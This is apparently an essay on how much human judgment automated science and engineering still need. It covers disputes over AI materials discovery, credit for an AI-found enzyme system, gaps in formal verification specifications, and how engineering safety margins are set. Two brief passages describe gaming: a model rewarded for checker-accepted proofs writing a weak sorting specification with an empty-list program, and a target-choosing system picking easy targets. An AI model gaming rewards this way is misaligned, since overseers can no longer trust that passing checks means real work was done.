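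Determining whether a powder contains a given compound depends on interpreting data. The reanalysis by Szymanski and colleagues deserves considerable weight because they had the original measurements, while Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct them from published graphs. Where the reanalysis is inconclusive, further measurements could help. For example, X-rays barely distinguish tin from antimony, so the X-ray pattern may not show whether those atoms are ordered, but another technique might.

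Stating the criterion explicitly resolves part of the disagreement. In the corrected paper, a synthesis counts as successful if it yields either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. By that standard Mg₃NiO₄ was a success, though people had to regrind and reheat it by hand. The A-Lab could therefore have made most of its targets without making any new materials.

Whether the A-Lab's materials were new is a separate dispute. Its team counted a target as new if the Materials Project, a database of computed structures, listed it and the main catalogue of known crystals did not. A program can apply this rule, but the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the catalogue lacks many that chemists know. A known disordered material could therefore pass as new because the database listed an ordered version of it. A fuller catalogue would fix much of this, but it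 would not settle whether silicon with a trace of another element is a new material. The trace hardly changes silicon's X-ray pattern but changes its electrical behaviour a lot. Leeman and colleagues say the answer may depend on the field. Once chemists in a field have agreed on an answer, a program can apply it.

### New compounds that nobody can use

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" that GNoME had predicted compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the database of stable structures and found a known relative of each. Because the underlying calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, many entries put nearly identical metals in a regular order that heat would scramble during synthesis.

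That is an error in the simulation, and better calculations could reduce it. But a compound can be stable without being useful. More than 41,000 of the 384,870 entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Those compounds may be stable, but GNoME's search did not require that anyone could obtain the ingredients, just as the lens design was not required to fit in a camera. A program can easily exclude actinium, but it could not score usefulness in general without information about what the material is for.

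DeepMind has since offered some evidence for the predictions. In a presentation for the company, Aykol (2024) pointed out that people had already made 736 of the predicted compounds and that another team had used GNoME's stability estimates to make new chlorides. Both results support the credibility of the predictions, but only the chlorides support their novelty. Neither result shows that the compounds are useful.

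### Credit for an enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's researchers had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. An agent noticed that one of the 20 sat beside a repeating DNA pattern resembling part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people did the laboratory work and that the system's function is still unknown.

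Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the group had not published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it for code and manuscripts. He worries that Anthropic may have trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

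Further experiments could show whether the system edits genes, but not who deserves credit for finding it. An outside audit of the training data might establish whether Mestre's work reached the model. If it didn't, scientists would still have to decide how much credit an unpublished earlier finding deserves. The agents also had to decide what counted as "interesting", which Anthropic's researchers had no instrument to measure.

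### Choosing targets without people

A system that chose its own drug targets would need a better test than its binding rate, because if developers rewarded it for binding, it could do well by choosing targets that are easy to bind. Similarly, an automated materials laboratory could raise its success rate by choosing compounds that are easy to make.

In a fair test, as in CASP, the system and a panel of experts would each commit to a list of targets before anyone knew the results. Research teams would then develop drugs against the targets on both lists with the same budget, without knowing who had chosen which target, and compare how patients fared. The lists would have to be long, because most drug projects fail, and the comparison could take more than a decade.

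If the system's targets led to better treatments, that would show it can find the causes of disease better than experts can. Showing that it needs no human judgment about which diseases to work on would also require its list to come out ahead whether researchers counted lives saved, years of life or years in good health. The best choice can depend on which of these they count, since one drug might give thousands of elderly patients three more months while another cures a few dozen children. If the system's list came out ahead on only some measures, someone would have to choose which one to use.

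## What a formal proof leaves to the person who wrote the specification

Software tests cover only the inputs that somebody runs. In *formal verification*, engineers write a specification of what a program must do and prove that the program meets it on every possible input. A proof checker then confirms the proof.

### Proving that a program sorts

Suppose a program should put lists of numbers in order. There are more than 10⁹⁶ lists of ten numbers of the size computers commonly store, so nobody can test them all. But a short proof covers every list of any length. Say the program starts with an empty output list and inserts the input numbers one at a time, each in its proper place. An empty list is in order, and inserting a number in its proper place keeps an ordered list in order, so the final output is in order.

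The specification here is "for every input, the output is in order". GenProg's faulty repair, which always returned an empty list, meets it as well. The obvious fix is to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, but even this can be too weak. If it means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The output has to be a *rearrangement* of the input. For an input x and an output y of n numbers, the specification becomes

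y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, and every number occurs as many times in y as in x

For plain numbers, one can prove that only one list meets both conditions. Its first number must be the smallest in the input, its second must be the smallest of those left, and so on.

A proof that a program meets its specification for sorting a list doesn't show that the output is the list somebody wanted. A clinic that sorts its patients by age may want two patients of the same age to stay in the order they arrived, but the specification allows either order. It also doesn't limit how long the program takes or forbid it from sending a copy of the list to a stranger. Perhaps the clinic wanted the oldest patient first. A proof can show that a specification allows only one output, but someone has to ask the clinic whether that output is the right one.

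### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Missing requirements are harder to spot in larger programs. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers. Their developers had proved that the central protocols, the rules that keep the computers consistent, were correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during a search of the three systems that lasted more than eight months.

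| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the program that searches for proofs had crashed |
| Unproved code that deals with the network and the disk | 11 | A server assumed that a request always arrives in one piece |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

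The other specification bug led to a disagreement about what the specification should have required. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet had a feature that recognised repeated requests. Without such a feature, a bank asked to move £100 might move £200. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature.

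IronFleet's developers said they already knew that their proof did not guarantee that each request would be handled exactly once. They had set out to prove linearizability, which as they understood it did not include that guarantee, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug because applications generally expect the guarantee. The two groups agreed on what the proof showed but disagreed about what users were entitled to expect, which no further proof could settle.

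The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that verification works. Four unverified systems in real use had a total of 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year, although Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the counts directly because those systems are larger and have many more users. A proved part can fail only if the programmer makes an error and the specification or the tools have a gap that lets that error through.

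Engineers can also search for gaps in a specification automatically. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and reruns the verification. If the damaged program still passes, the specification didn't require whatever the tool disabled. In three of IronFleet's functions, the tool took on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing guarantee about repeated requests. An engineer still has to decide whether each gap matters. The method cannot find a requirement that the program and the specification both lack, because there is nothing to disable.

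### The proved part of CompCert

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so nobody has to work out the correct output in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

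One of these was CompCert, and its developers had proved much of it correct. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in an unproved part that handles the source code first. In one of them, a program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1, and CompCert translated the test so that it came out false. Two more bugs came from the formal description of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. Another tool caught the oversized numbers before they did any harm.

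The middle of a compiler rewrites code to make it run faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert, whose developers had proved this part correct. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time testing the development version of CompCert with Csmith, their random program generator, and had found no case where it produced wrong code. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the proofs to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports.

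This is strong evidence for verification because Csmith's developers designed it to find bugs in the middle of a compiler. Compilers also suit verification because their main requirement is easy to state. The translated program must do what the original program means, and a published standard defines what C programs mean, so one specification covers every C program. But people have to express the standard in formal logic, and Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later said that confidence in CompCert depends on getting the formal descriptions of C and the processor right.

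### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers warn in Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want". In 2009 they proved that seL4's C code does what its specification describes. They have since proved that the specification itself implies two security properties, *integrity* (nothing can change data without permission) and *confidentiality* (nothing can read data without permission). A specification that allowed one program to overwrite another's data would have failed this second proof, so the developers didn't have to rely on somebody noticing the problem while reading.

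The main assumptions that remain, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, are these:

- About 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

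The developers know the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes, and the proof does not cover timing. The developers see the list of assumptions as a strength because checking a few small, specific assumptions is much less work than checking thousands of lines of code. Engineers can also use the list to decide where to concentrate their tests.

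But the list covers only what the proof needs to be valid. seL4 acknowledges that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties capture. The developers also acknowledge that their treatment of memory is weaker, because they had to work out for themselves which conditions to prove, and the proof checker cannot tell whether they missed one.

### When a machine writes the formal statement

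People wrote the specifications for all these systems, but language models can now write programs, specifications and proofs. If a developer rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, the model can earn the reward on a sorting task by specifying only that the output is in order and writing a program that always returns an empty list. The reward is verifiable, but it favours weak specifications, so someone has to set the specification before training or read the one the model wrote.

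A reader can test a machine-written specification on examples. For the input 3, 1, 3, a good specification of sorting should accept 1, 3, 3 and reject both 1, 3 and the empty list. Judging single cases is usually easier than judging a general rule. But examples, like software tests, can miss a gap. A developer could also have a second model write its own specification and try to prove that the two are equivalent. This would expose a mistake by either model, unless both had misread the request in the same way.

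Mathematicians face the same problem with Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A statement in Lean can look right but mean something else. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so by convention 3 − 5 is 0, and it can be proved that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. The proof is valid, but a reader who takes the statement as ordinary arithmetic will be misled. Someone translating a theorem into Lean can also include an assumption that nothing satisfies, and then any conclusion follows.

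*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people call *autoformalisation*. In one, somebody has already translated the theorem faithfully, and the machine must produce any proof of it that Lean accepts. In the other, the machine must translate an entire text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing the meaning. Success at the first shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original written proof was correct.

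Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in every case. Their result is about what a machine could do for every possible text, so it gives no estimate of how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one.

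The mismatch may do little harm. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians can rely on Lean to know whether the theorem is true, but those who read the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that no checker has confirmed.

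### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

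A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument, and that two of the papers built on the faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Proof checkers are very good at catching wrong signs, so the error supports the mathematicians who wanted OpenAI to announce the formally verified results first.

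Even when a manuscript comes with Lean code, someone has to check what the code proves. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a count by the Xena Project, a blog about mathematics in Lean. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38, or 13 percent, had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove the general case of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result that the paper lists as Corollary 5.4.

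The 13 percent figure isn't the rate at which the model mistranslates theorems, because OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and the Xena Project's impression is that the company published before some translations were complete. The true rate of unfaithful translation could also be higher, since code that appears to state the main theorem may rest on a wrong definition. But the count does show that a paper can have valid Lean code without a verified main result. To check whether the code verifies the main result, someone who understands both the code and the paper has to compare the theorem in each, including the definitions it uses.

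### Whether judgment has only moved

Verification moves human judgment from the program to the specification, as the dispute over IronFleet shows. This can still save a great deal of work if the specification is easier to judge than the program.

Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems of between 20,000 and 54,000 lines. The parts where they found bugs, including the specifications, typically came to a few hundred lines. If a careful engineer reads 100 lines an hour, 54,000 lines take 540 hours and 500 lines take five. Specifications are dense, and Fonseca and colleagues say IronFleet's missing guarantee wasn't obvious to them at first. But even if each line took ten times as long, 500 lines would take only 50 hours. The time saved grows whenever the developers rewrite the program, because they can keep the specification and let the checker confirm the new version.

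The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales's proof took hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that after years of review, a journal's referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. With a formal proof, the referees would need to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, such as the definition of density.

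Producing a formal proof used to take so much work that it could cancel out the saving. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes considerable disagreement about whether verification is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. If language models keep reducing that work, the objection will weaken, and reading specifications, which designs for guaranteed-safe AI leave to people, will become a larger share of the work that remains.

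Verification saves little human work when the specification is about as long as the program. An exact specification for an income tax program would have to repeat most of the tax rules, so checking it against the law might take an official as much work as checking the program directly.

A formal proof saves the most work when the specification is short, stays the same through many versions of the program, and uses terms that everyone understands the same way. A compiler's specification isn't especially short, but it applies to so many programs that it is worth reading carefully. IronFleet's specification was much shorter than its program, but its developers and Fonseca's team read "linearizability" differently. An engineer who relied on the proof would have had to ask which meaning the developers intended.

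## How safety margins and acceptable-risk limits are set

Structural engineers seldom decide from scratch whether a beam is strong enough. They follow a *design code*, a published set of rules about how much load to assume and how much strength to provide. A program can check a design against most of these rules, but the rules themselves depend on human judgment, because people had to decide how often a structure may fail before they could write them.

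### Two designs with the same safety factor

The simplest rule uses a *safety factor*, a structure's strength divided by the load engineers expect it to carry. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building a flying machine to hold about five times his own weight, as Muller and Schmid recount in *Factor of Safety* (1978), a history of the idea in American military aviation.

A safety factor doesn't show how likely a structure is to fail. Beams from the same mill vary in strength, and nobody knows in advance how heavy the worst snowfall on a roof will be. Engineers can allow for both kinds of variation with the *reliability index*:

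β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

Here μ_R is the mean strength and μ_S is the mean load. The standard deviations σ_R and σ_S measure how widely strength and load vary. If the two vary independently and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the index determines the probability that the load will exceed the strength.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 300 | 300 |
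| Mean load | 180 | 180 |
| Safety factor | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 30 | 45 |
| Standard deviation of load | 20 | 36 |
| Reliability index | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Probability of failure | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The second design is more than 40 times as likely to fail, although both have the same safety factor. To raise its index to 3.3, the designer would need a mean strength of about 420, which gives a safety factor of 2.3, assuming that the variation in strength grew in proportion to the mean.

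The index is therefore a better guide than the factor, and in principle engineers can measure everything in the formula. But a design with an index of 3.3 is safe enough only if somebody has decided that 0.0004 is an acceptable probability of failure.

### Where the targets come from

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists, has published tentative targets. The table from its *Target Reliability* gives the reliability index for one year and the approximate chance of failure in that year.

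| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in a million) |

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) groups structures into consequence classes by comparing the cost of a failure with the cost of construction. Silos and farm buildings are in the first class, offices and flats in the second, and hospitals and main bridges in the third. Where the cost of failure is extreme relative to the cost of construction, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built at all.

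The targets themselves come from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. Extra material costs money now and reduces the expected loss from failure, so the best design is the one that minimises

construction cost + (probability of failure × cost of failure)

A program can find this minimum easily when only money is at stake. If people could die, someone must first put a value on their lives, and JCSS concedes that the answer then becomes more controversial.

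The rows of the table also reflect a judgment about fairness. A hospital where extra safety is expensive may have 100 times the chance of collapse of one where it is cheap. This makes sense to someone who wants each pound to save as many lives as possible, but the patients in the first hospital might reasonably object. Existing buildings also usually get lower safety targets, because strengthening them costs more than strengthening a design before it is built.

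The Eurocode, Europe's common set of rules for structural design, also sorts structures into three consequence classes. Its 2002 edition sets their reliability targets at 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3 over 50 years. Its one-year target for ordinary homes and offices is 4.7, which allows about a tenth as many failures as JCSS's target of 4.2 for the most common case. Engineers could not determine which target is right by measuring steel or snow. Countries can choose some of the Eurocode's factors, classes and methods, according to the edition published by BSI, the British standards body.

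Most engineers who use a code never calculate an index. They multiply the expected loads by one set of factors and divide the strengths of materials by another. The people who write the code choose these factors by *calibration*:

1. They collect typical designs that the old code allowed, with various materials and loads.
2. They calculate the reliability index of each.
3. They choose a target, often close to the average of these indices.
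4. They adjust the new factors until designs under the new code come as close to the target as possible.

For the last step, a program can minimise the sum of w·(β − β_target)² over hundreds of designs, where w reflects how common each type is. The third step rests on the belief that the old buildings were safe enough, since few fell down and the public tolerated the result. That is good evidence that they weren't much too weak, but poor evidence that they weren't wastefully strong, because a building that is stronger than necessary gives no sign of it.

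### How aviation arrived at 1.5

American aircraft designers in the 1920s generally assumed a safety factor of 2.0, meaning that an aircraft could bear twice the largest load it was likely to meet. Flight tests cast doubt on this assumption. In 1930 a fighter that was supposed to survive 12 times the force of gravity reached 9 times in flight, which implies a factor of only 1.33.

In the same tests, the loads on the tail were about two-thirds of the values designers had used. One report assumed that the safety factor should be 2.0 and concluded that designers needed to use higher loads. Another assumed that designers had added 50 percent to the expected load and found that the measurements agreed with this. Muller and Schmid point out that the two reports reached different conclusions from the same data because they started from different safety factors.

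A. Epstein, who wrote the Army Air Corps's structural specification, recalled that aircraft were flying at two-thirds or more of their design loads without structural damage, so a lower factor began to seem natural. Designing for the highest load on record with a factor of 1.5 would have required aircraft to withstand 15.75 times the force of gravity, which the engineers rejected because it would have added weight and reduced performance. The Air Corps made 1.5 a general requirement in March 1934, and Epstein later described its origin as "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations".

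Modlin and Zipay, two NASA structural engineers, say in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (2014) that nobody could have justified the 1.5 factor of safety statistically when it was adopted. American law now requires it for airliners. Decades of safe flying show that 1.5 is enough when engineers also do everything else well, but they don't show that 1.4 would be too little.

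Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, estimate that lowering the factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4 percent of an aircraft's structural weight. Their simplified estimate of the danger assumes that loads follow a normal distribution and that the *limit load*, the largest that designers plan for in service, lies three standard deviations out. An aircraft with a factor of 1.5 then fails at 4.5 standard deviations and one with a factor of 1.4 at 4.2, so the chance that a load exceeds the strength rises from about 3 in a million to 13 in a million. A program could calculate the weight saved and the chance of failure for any factor, but somebody has to decide whether the lighter aircraft is worth the extra danger.

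### Four ways to find an acceptable risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from people's behaviour. If a society has lived with a technology for a long time, its record of deaths and benefits may show how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station and used this as a benchmark for nuclear power. He also estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from risks that others impose on them.

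Starr's method infers acceptable risk from what people have done, without asking them. It assumes that they knew the risks, had alternatives and were content with the result. *Risk Within Reason* casts doubt on this assumption, arguing that society overreacts to some risks and virtually ignores others. If so, the current level of a risk may be a mistake, and a machine that learned from it would repeat that mistake.

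Surveys are the other obvious source of evidence about acceptable risk, as Otway and Cohen (1975) noted in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought that current risks were too high, so they did not accept all the risks they lived with. The risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits, but the levels they called acceptable tended to rise with the benefit.

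The answers of 76 members of one organisation can't represent the views of a whole country, and respondents can tell a researcher that a risk should be lower without having to pay for the reduction. The answers also depend on who is asked. Participants at one conference on comparing risks knew far more about the subject than the public did, and they gave more weight to the number of deaths. Members of the public cared relatively more about whether a risk was dreaded, voluntary or controllable.

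A third method puts a money value on preventing a death. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* shows how to derive this value from a survey about small risks. If people would each pay $500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death.

Suppose an office building has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse would kill 20 people. Strengthening the building for $300,000 would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. Over 50 years this would prevent 0.09 expected deaths, at a cost of about $3.3 million per life, so the work is worth paying for if the owner values a life at more than that. Nobody has to judge the building itself, because the value of a life already reflects what people are willing to pay for safety. But poorer people can afford to pay less, so someone has to decide whether to use one value for everybody.

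Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally intolerable. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for further precautions unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Executive first set out this scheme for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s.

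If strengthening the office building cost $900,000, the cost would be $10 million per life saved. An owner who used a value of $5 million per life would not do the work, but a British regulator might require it, on the grounds that a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. A program could apply the rule if officials fixed the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Until they do, somebody has to judge each case in the middle band.

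### Whether probabilities can replace safety factors

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues for replacing safety factors with the probability of failure. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio does too, and a single safety factor gives only the middle of that ratio's distribution. Two designs, both with a safety factor of 1.67, illustrate the problem.

Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. They think probabilistic analysis is especially useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure. But most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to produce an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

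Such low targets support Doorn and Hansson's argument. To check a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 a year directly, engineers would have to watch hundreds of thousands of similar buildings for a year and would see only a few collapses. In practice, they measure ordinary variation and extrapolate to extremes they have rarely observed. They also cannot measure the variation in a danger nobody has thought of.

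A probability may express a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that this approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers still add other protections. One is robustness, which means designing a structure so that the loss of one part doesn't bring down the rest.

Safety factors give less protection against the unknown than their supporters might hope. Engineers have kept a safety factor of 1.5 for 90 years but have disagreed about what it is for. In 1939 an Air Corps official considered lowering it, and others persuaded him not to by explaining that it covered many uncertainties, including fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis. Zipay and colleagues insist that it does not cover errors in analysis, poor design or manufacturing mistakes. They say it is for unexpectedly high loads,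 the bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed.

### Judging once for many structures

Clausen and Cantwell conclude in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that safety-factor rules are methods for making decisions, not criteria of rightness. Requiring a factor of 1.5 is a reasonable way to decide when information is incomplete and the decision can't wait, but the factor isn't what makes a design safe. For a machine, a code is therefore a proxy for safety, though one that people have tested against many years of experience.

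The best argument for codes is that people can make a difficult judgment once, in public, and then apply it thousands of times without judging each case again. Before NASA had a shared standard, its centres' requirements differed so much that, by the early 1990s, joint projects had to verify identical hardware under different criteria, at extra cost. A group of structural engineers from all the centres agreed on common minimum factors, which NASA published as a standard in 1996. Zipay and colleagues say the standard rests on the group's "consensus judgment".

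That group agreed on the same minimum for crewed and uncrewed spacecraft, 1.4 for metal structures, because going lower would have saved little weight for the added risk. Someone who thinks a crew deserves a larger margin can find the number and argue against it, which would be much harder to do with an engineer's unexplained feeling that a particular tank looked strong enough. The British process allows for such arguments, since BSI planned a public consultation before setting the country's choices under the Eurocode.

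A published safety margin or risk limit gives builders, and any program that works for them, a definite requirement to meet. People with different values can still disagree about where it should be set, just as they can still disagree about how many houses a marsh is worth after a council has assigned weights to each.

### A structure outside the code's experience

A structural design code is most reliable for structures like those its writers used to calibrate it. *Basis of structural design*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that special works such as nuclear installations and dams may need provisions beyond those in the Eurocode.

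The decision about acceptable danger can often carry over to a new kind of structure, because the JCSS targets depend on consequences and costs, not on the type of structure. The safety factors are harder to carry over. If engineers don't know how the strength and load of a new structure vary, they don't know whether a factor of 1.67 gives an index of 3.3, as in the first design above, or 2.1, as in the second. They can find out by testing, which requires no judgment about values.

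American engineers had to choose safety factors for the booster rocket that would launch the X-20, a planned crewed spaceplane. The booster was a large pressurised tank that also had to bear flight loads and heat, unlike the structures on which the aircraft factor of 1.5 was based. The engineers chose a factor of 1.4 against breaking and 1.1 against *yield*, the point at which metal bends permanently. They intended the two factors to be used together, and only for that booster.

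NASA's later programmes accepted the safety factor of 1.4 with a yield factor of only 1.0. Engineers compensated for the smaller margin with measures such as updating the rocket's steering software on launch day to limit the loads. They could do this because they knew that a lower factor meant a higher chance of failure. A computer program given only the number 1.4 would have no basis for adding those safeguards.

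A safety factor of 2.0 for untested spacecraft parts spread in a similar way. NASA and the Air Force had accepted it for modifications to payloads that had already passed tests, and the space station's rules allowed it for certain untested structures. It then became an informal rule for untested structures in general. Zipay and colleagues reject that rule, and NASA required a case-by-case decision in a later programme. In its guidelines for one-of-a-kind aircraft, NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center treats the standard approaches as starting points and distinguishes them by whether engineers have test results and flight data.

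New structures can also fail in new ways. In November 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, an unusually slender suspension bridge in Washington State, twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for a much greater steady wind pressure, but had not foreseen that wind could make such a light deck oscillate. A larger safety factor against steady pressure would not have addressed the oscillation. Engineers now test for this kind of oscillation, so programs can check for it.

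A machine could also create unfamiliar structures while following the code exactly. Human designers often leave some parts stronger than necessary, for convenience or because parts come in standard sizes. A program that searches for the cheapest design would trim every part until it only just met the target. If a structure has 50 such parts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a year, and any single failure would bring it down, its yearly chance of collapse could be as high as 1 in 2,000. The chance would be lower if the same storms threatened all the parts, because the failures would tend to happen together. JCSS says that structures with several equally important ways to fail need a higher target, so a program that checked each part separately would approve a building that falls short of the standard.

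## Showing people the tradeoffs instead of resolving them

A council that gives a program weights, or a committee that sets a limit on acceptable risk, has to decide before anyone has seen the designs. The program can instead find the options worth considering and let a person choose among them. Nobody then has to give it weights or say in advance how much money a shorter journey is worth.

### Three transit plans

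The city that wants a new transit network might have three plans to compare:

| Plan | Yearly cost (£ million) | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 |
| B | 5 | 50 |
| C | 6 | 30 |

One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of these plans dominates another, because A is the cheapest, C is the fastest, and B is cheaper than C and faster than A. But C would dominate a slower plan D that also cost £6 million and took 35 minutes. The plans that no other plan dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, and a program can find them without weighting the objectives.

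If the city fixed a weight instead, the program would give each plan the score

cost + v · journey time

and choose the lowest. Here v is the value of a minute in millions of pounds. B costs 3 more than A and saves 10 minutes, so it beats A only if v is above 0.3. C costs 1 more than B and saves 20 minutes, so B beats C only if v is below 0.05. No value of v meets both conditions, so no weighted sum ever selects B. On a graph, B lies above the straight line from A to C, which at a cost of 5 passes through 37.5 minutes.

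Yet a city with exactly £5 million to spend would want B, the fastest plan it can afford. It could give the program its budget as a limit, but somebody would have to think of that before the search. Holliday's cost function for Laval is also a weighted sum, so a network in B's position would never score best, whatever the value of α.

In some tasks a system can do without options like B. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a system allowed to choose at random between strategies can get average results that fall between theirs. Using A a quarter of the time and C the rest would, on average, cost £5 million and give 37.5-minute journeys, which beats B. But a city can't have a tunnel only some of the time, and Hayes and colleagues expect patients would object if doctors chose their medicines at random.

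### Deciding before, after or during the search

Engineers who set the weights in advance usually try some values, see what the system does and adjust them until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineers may never try the weights that would have worked much better. The effect of a weight is also hard to predict, since doubling the reward for producing power need not double the power. And the engineers end up making decisions that belong to someone else. At a reservoir, for example, they would decide how much flood risk to accept in exchange for more electricity, which Hayes and colleagues consider a government's job.

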